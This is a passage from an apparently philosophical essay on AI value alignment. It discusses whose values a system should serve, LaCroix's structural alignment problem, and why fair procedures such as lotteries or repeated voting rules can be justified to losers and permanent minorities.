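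More recent work concerns who gets to take part in a compromise. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. He distinguishes the developers and companies behind a system from the people it affects. In predictive policing, for example, software may learn from biased arrest records, and the communities that suffer most have the least opportunity to correct it. If only the police and the software company negotiated the standards, the software could meet all of them and still treat those communities badly.

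LaCroix concludes that institutions must keep managing such conflicts after an AI is in use. This gives the losers a chance to change the standards later, which is valuable when people's values may change too. But the institutions also need rules about who can challenge a decision and who makes the final one.

A good assistant would serve many eccentrics well. It would help the grass-counter without telling him to do something more worthwhile. It would have more trouble with the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays, if his preferences switch at midnight. Even though it serves only one person, it would have to choose between his preferences on Sunday and his preferences on Tuesday.

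Caligula would have no use for an assistant that refused to hurt people. Tan and colleagues hope that largely self-interested people will follow shared rules because they gain from cooperating and would lose by breaking them. Caligula might obey for the same reason if other people could stop him, but he would break the rules as soon as that let him cause more suffering.

### Choosing a winner and choosing a procedure

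Builders who have to settle all these questions can still say that they are choosing a fair procedure rather than a winner. For example, two parents who each want the last place in a lifeboat for their child can draw lots. The parent who loses knows that her child had an equal chance. She would have a much stronger complaint if the captain had given the place to the child he liked better.

Choosing a procedure is harder to separate from choosing a winner when everyone can predict the result. Suppose A, B and C know their scores and have to choose among the majority rule, the highest total and the best worst-case score. If they take a majority vote, A and B will choose the majority rule, because it leads to X. If they go by the highest total, they will choose that rule, because it leads to Z, and if they go by the best worst-case score, they will choose that one, because it leads to Y. Another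 round of decisions doesn't help, because they will choose whichever rule they use to decide.

The choice of rule is fairer if A, B and C make it before they know what the decisions will be, and then use the same rule many times. A and B will sometimes be in the minority too. When C loses, A and B can reply that the rule would have counted against them if their places had been reversed. Gibbard thinks this kind of reply has moral force, because C would have agreed to the rule before knowing how it would turn out.

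That answer would be false if people who care about birds were always outnumbered by people who keep sheep. C would then lose every vote and could have predicted this from the start. The builders can justify a procedure to C only if it gives permanent minorities something, perhaps a share of the land or more votes on the issues they care about most. This rules out simple majority voting in such a society but leaves several other procedures.

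On Street's view, even a good justification gives C a reason to accept the result only if something in C's own standpoint supports accepting it. Something probably does, since most people want to live on fair terms with their neighbours. Nothing in Caligula's standpoint does, so the builders can't justify any fair procedure to him. But if the builders value fairness, they have reason to use a fair procedure anyway, just as people who hate torture have reason to stop him without his agreement.

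A fair procedure therefore favours people who care about fairness over people who don't. It still takes much less from the losers than an AI with A's values would. C may lose this piece of land but can still care about birds and ask for the next piece.
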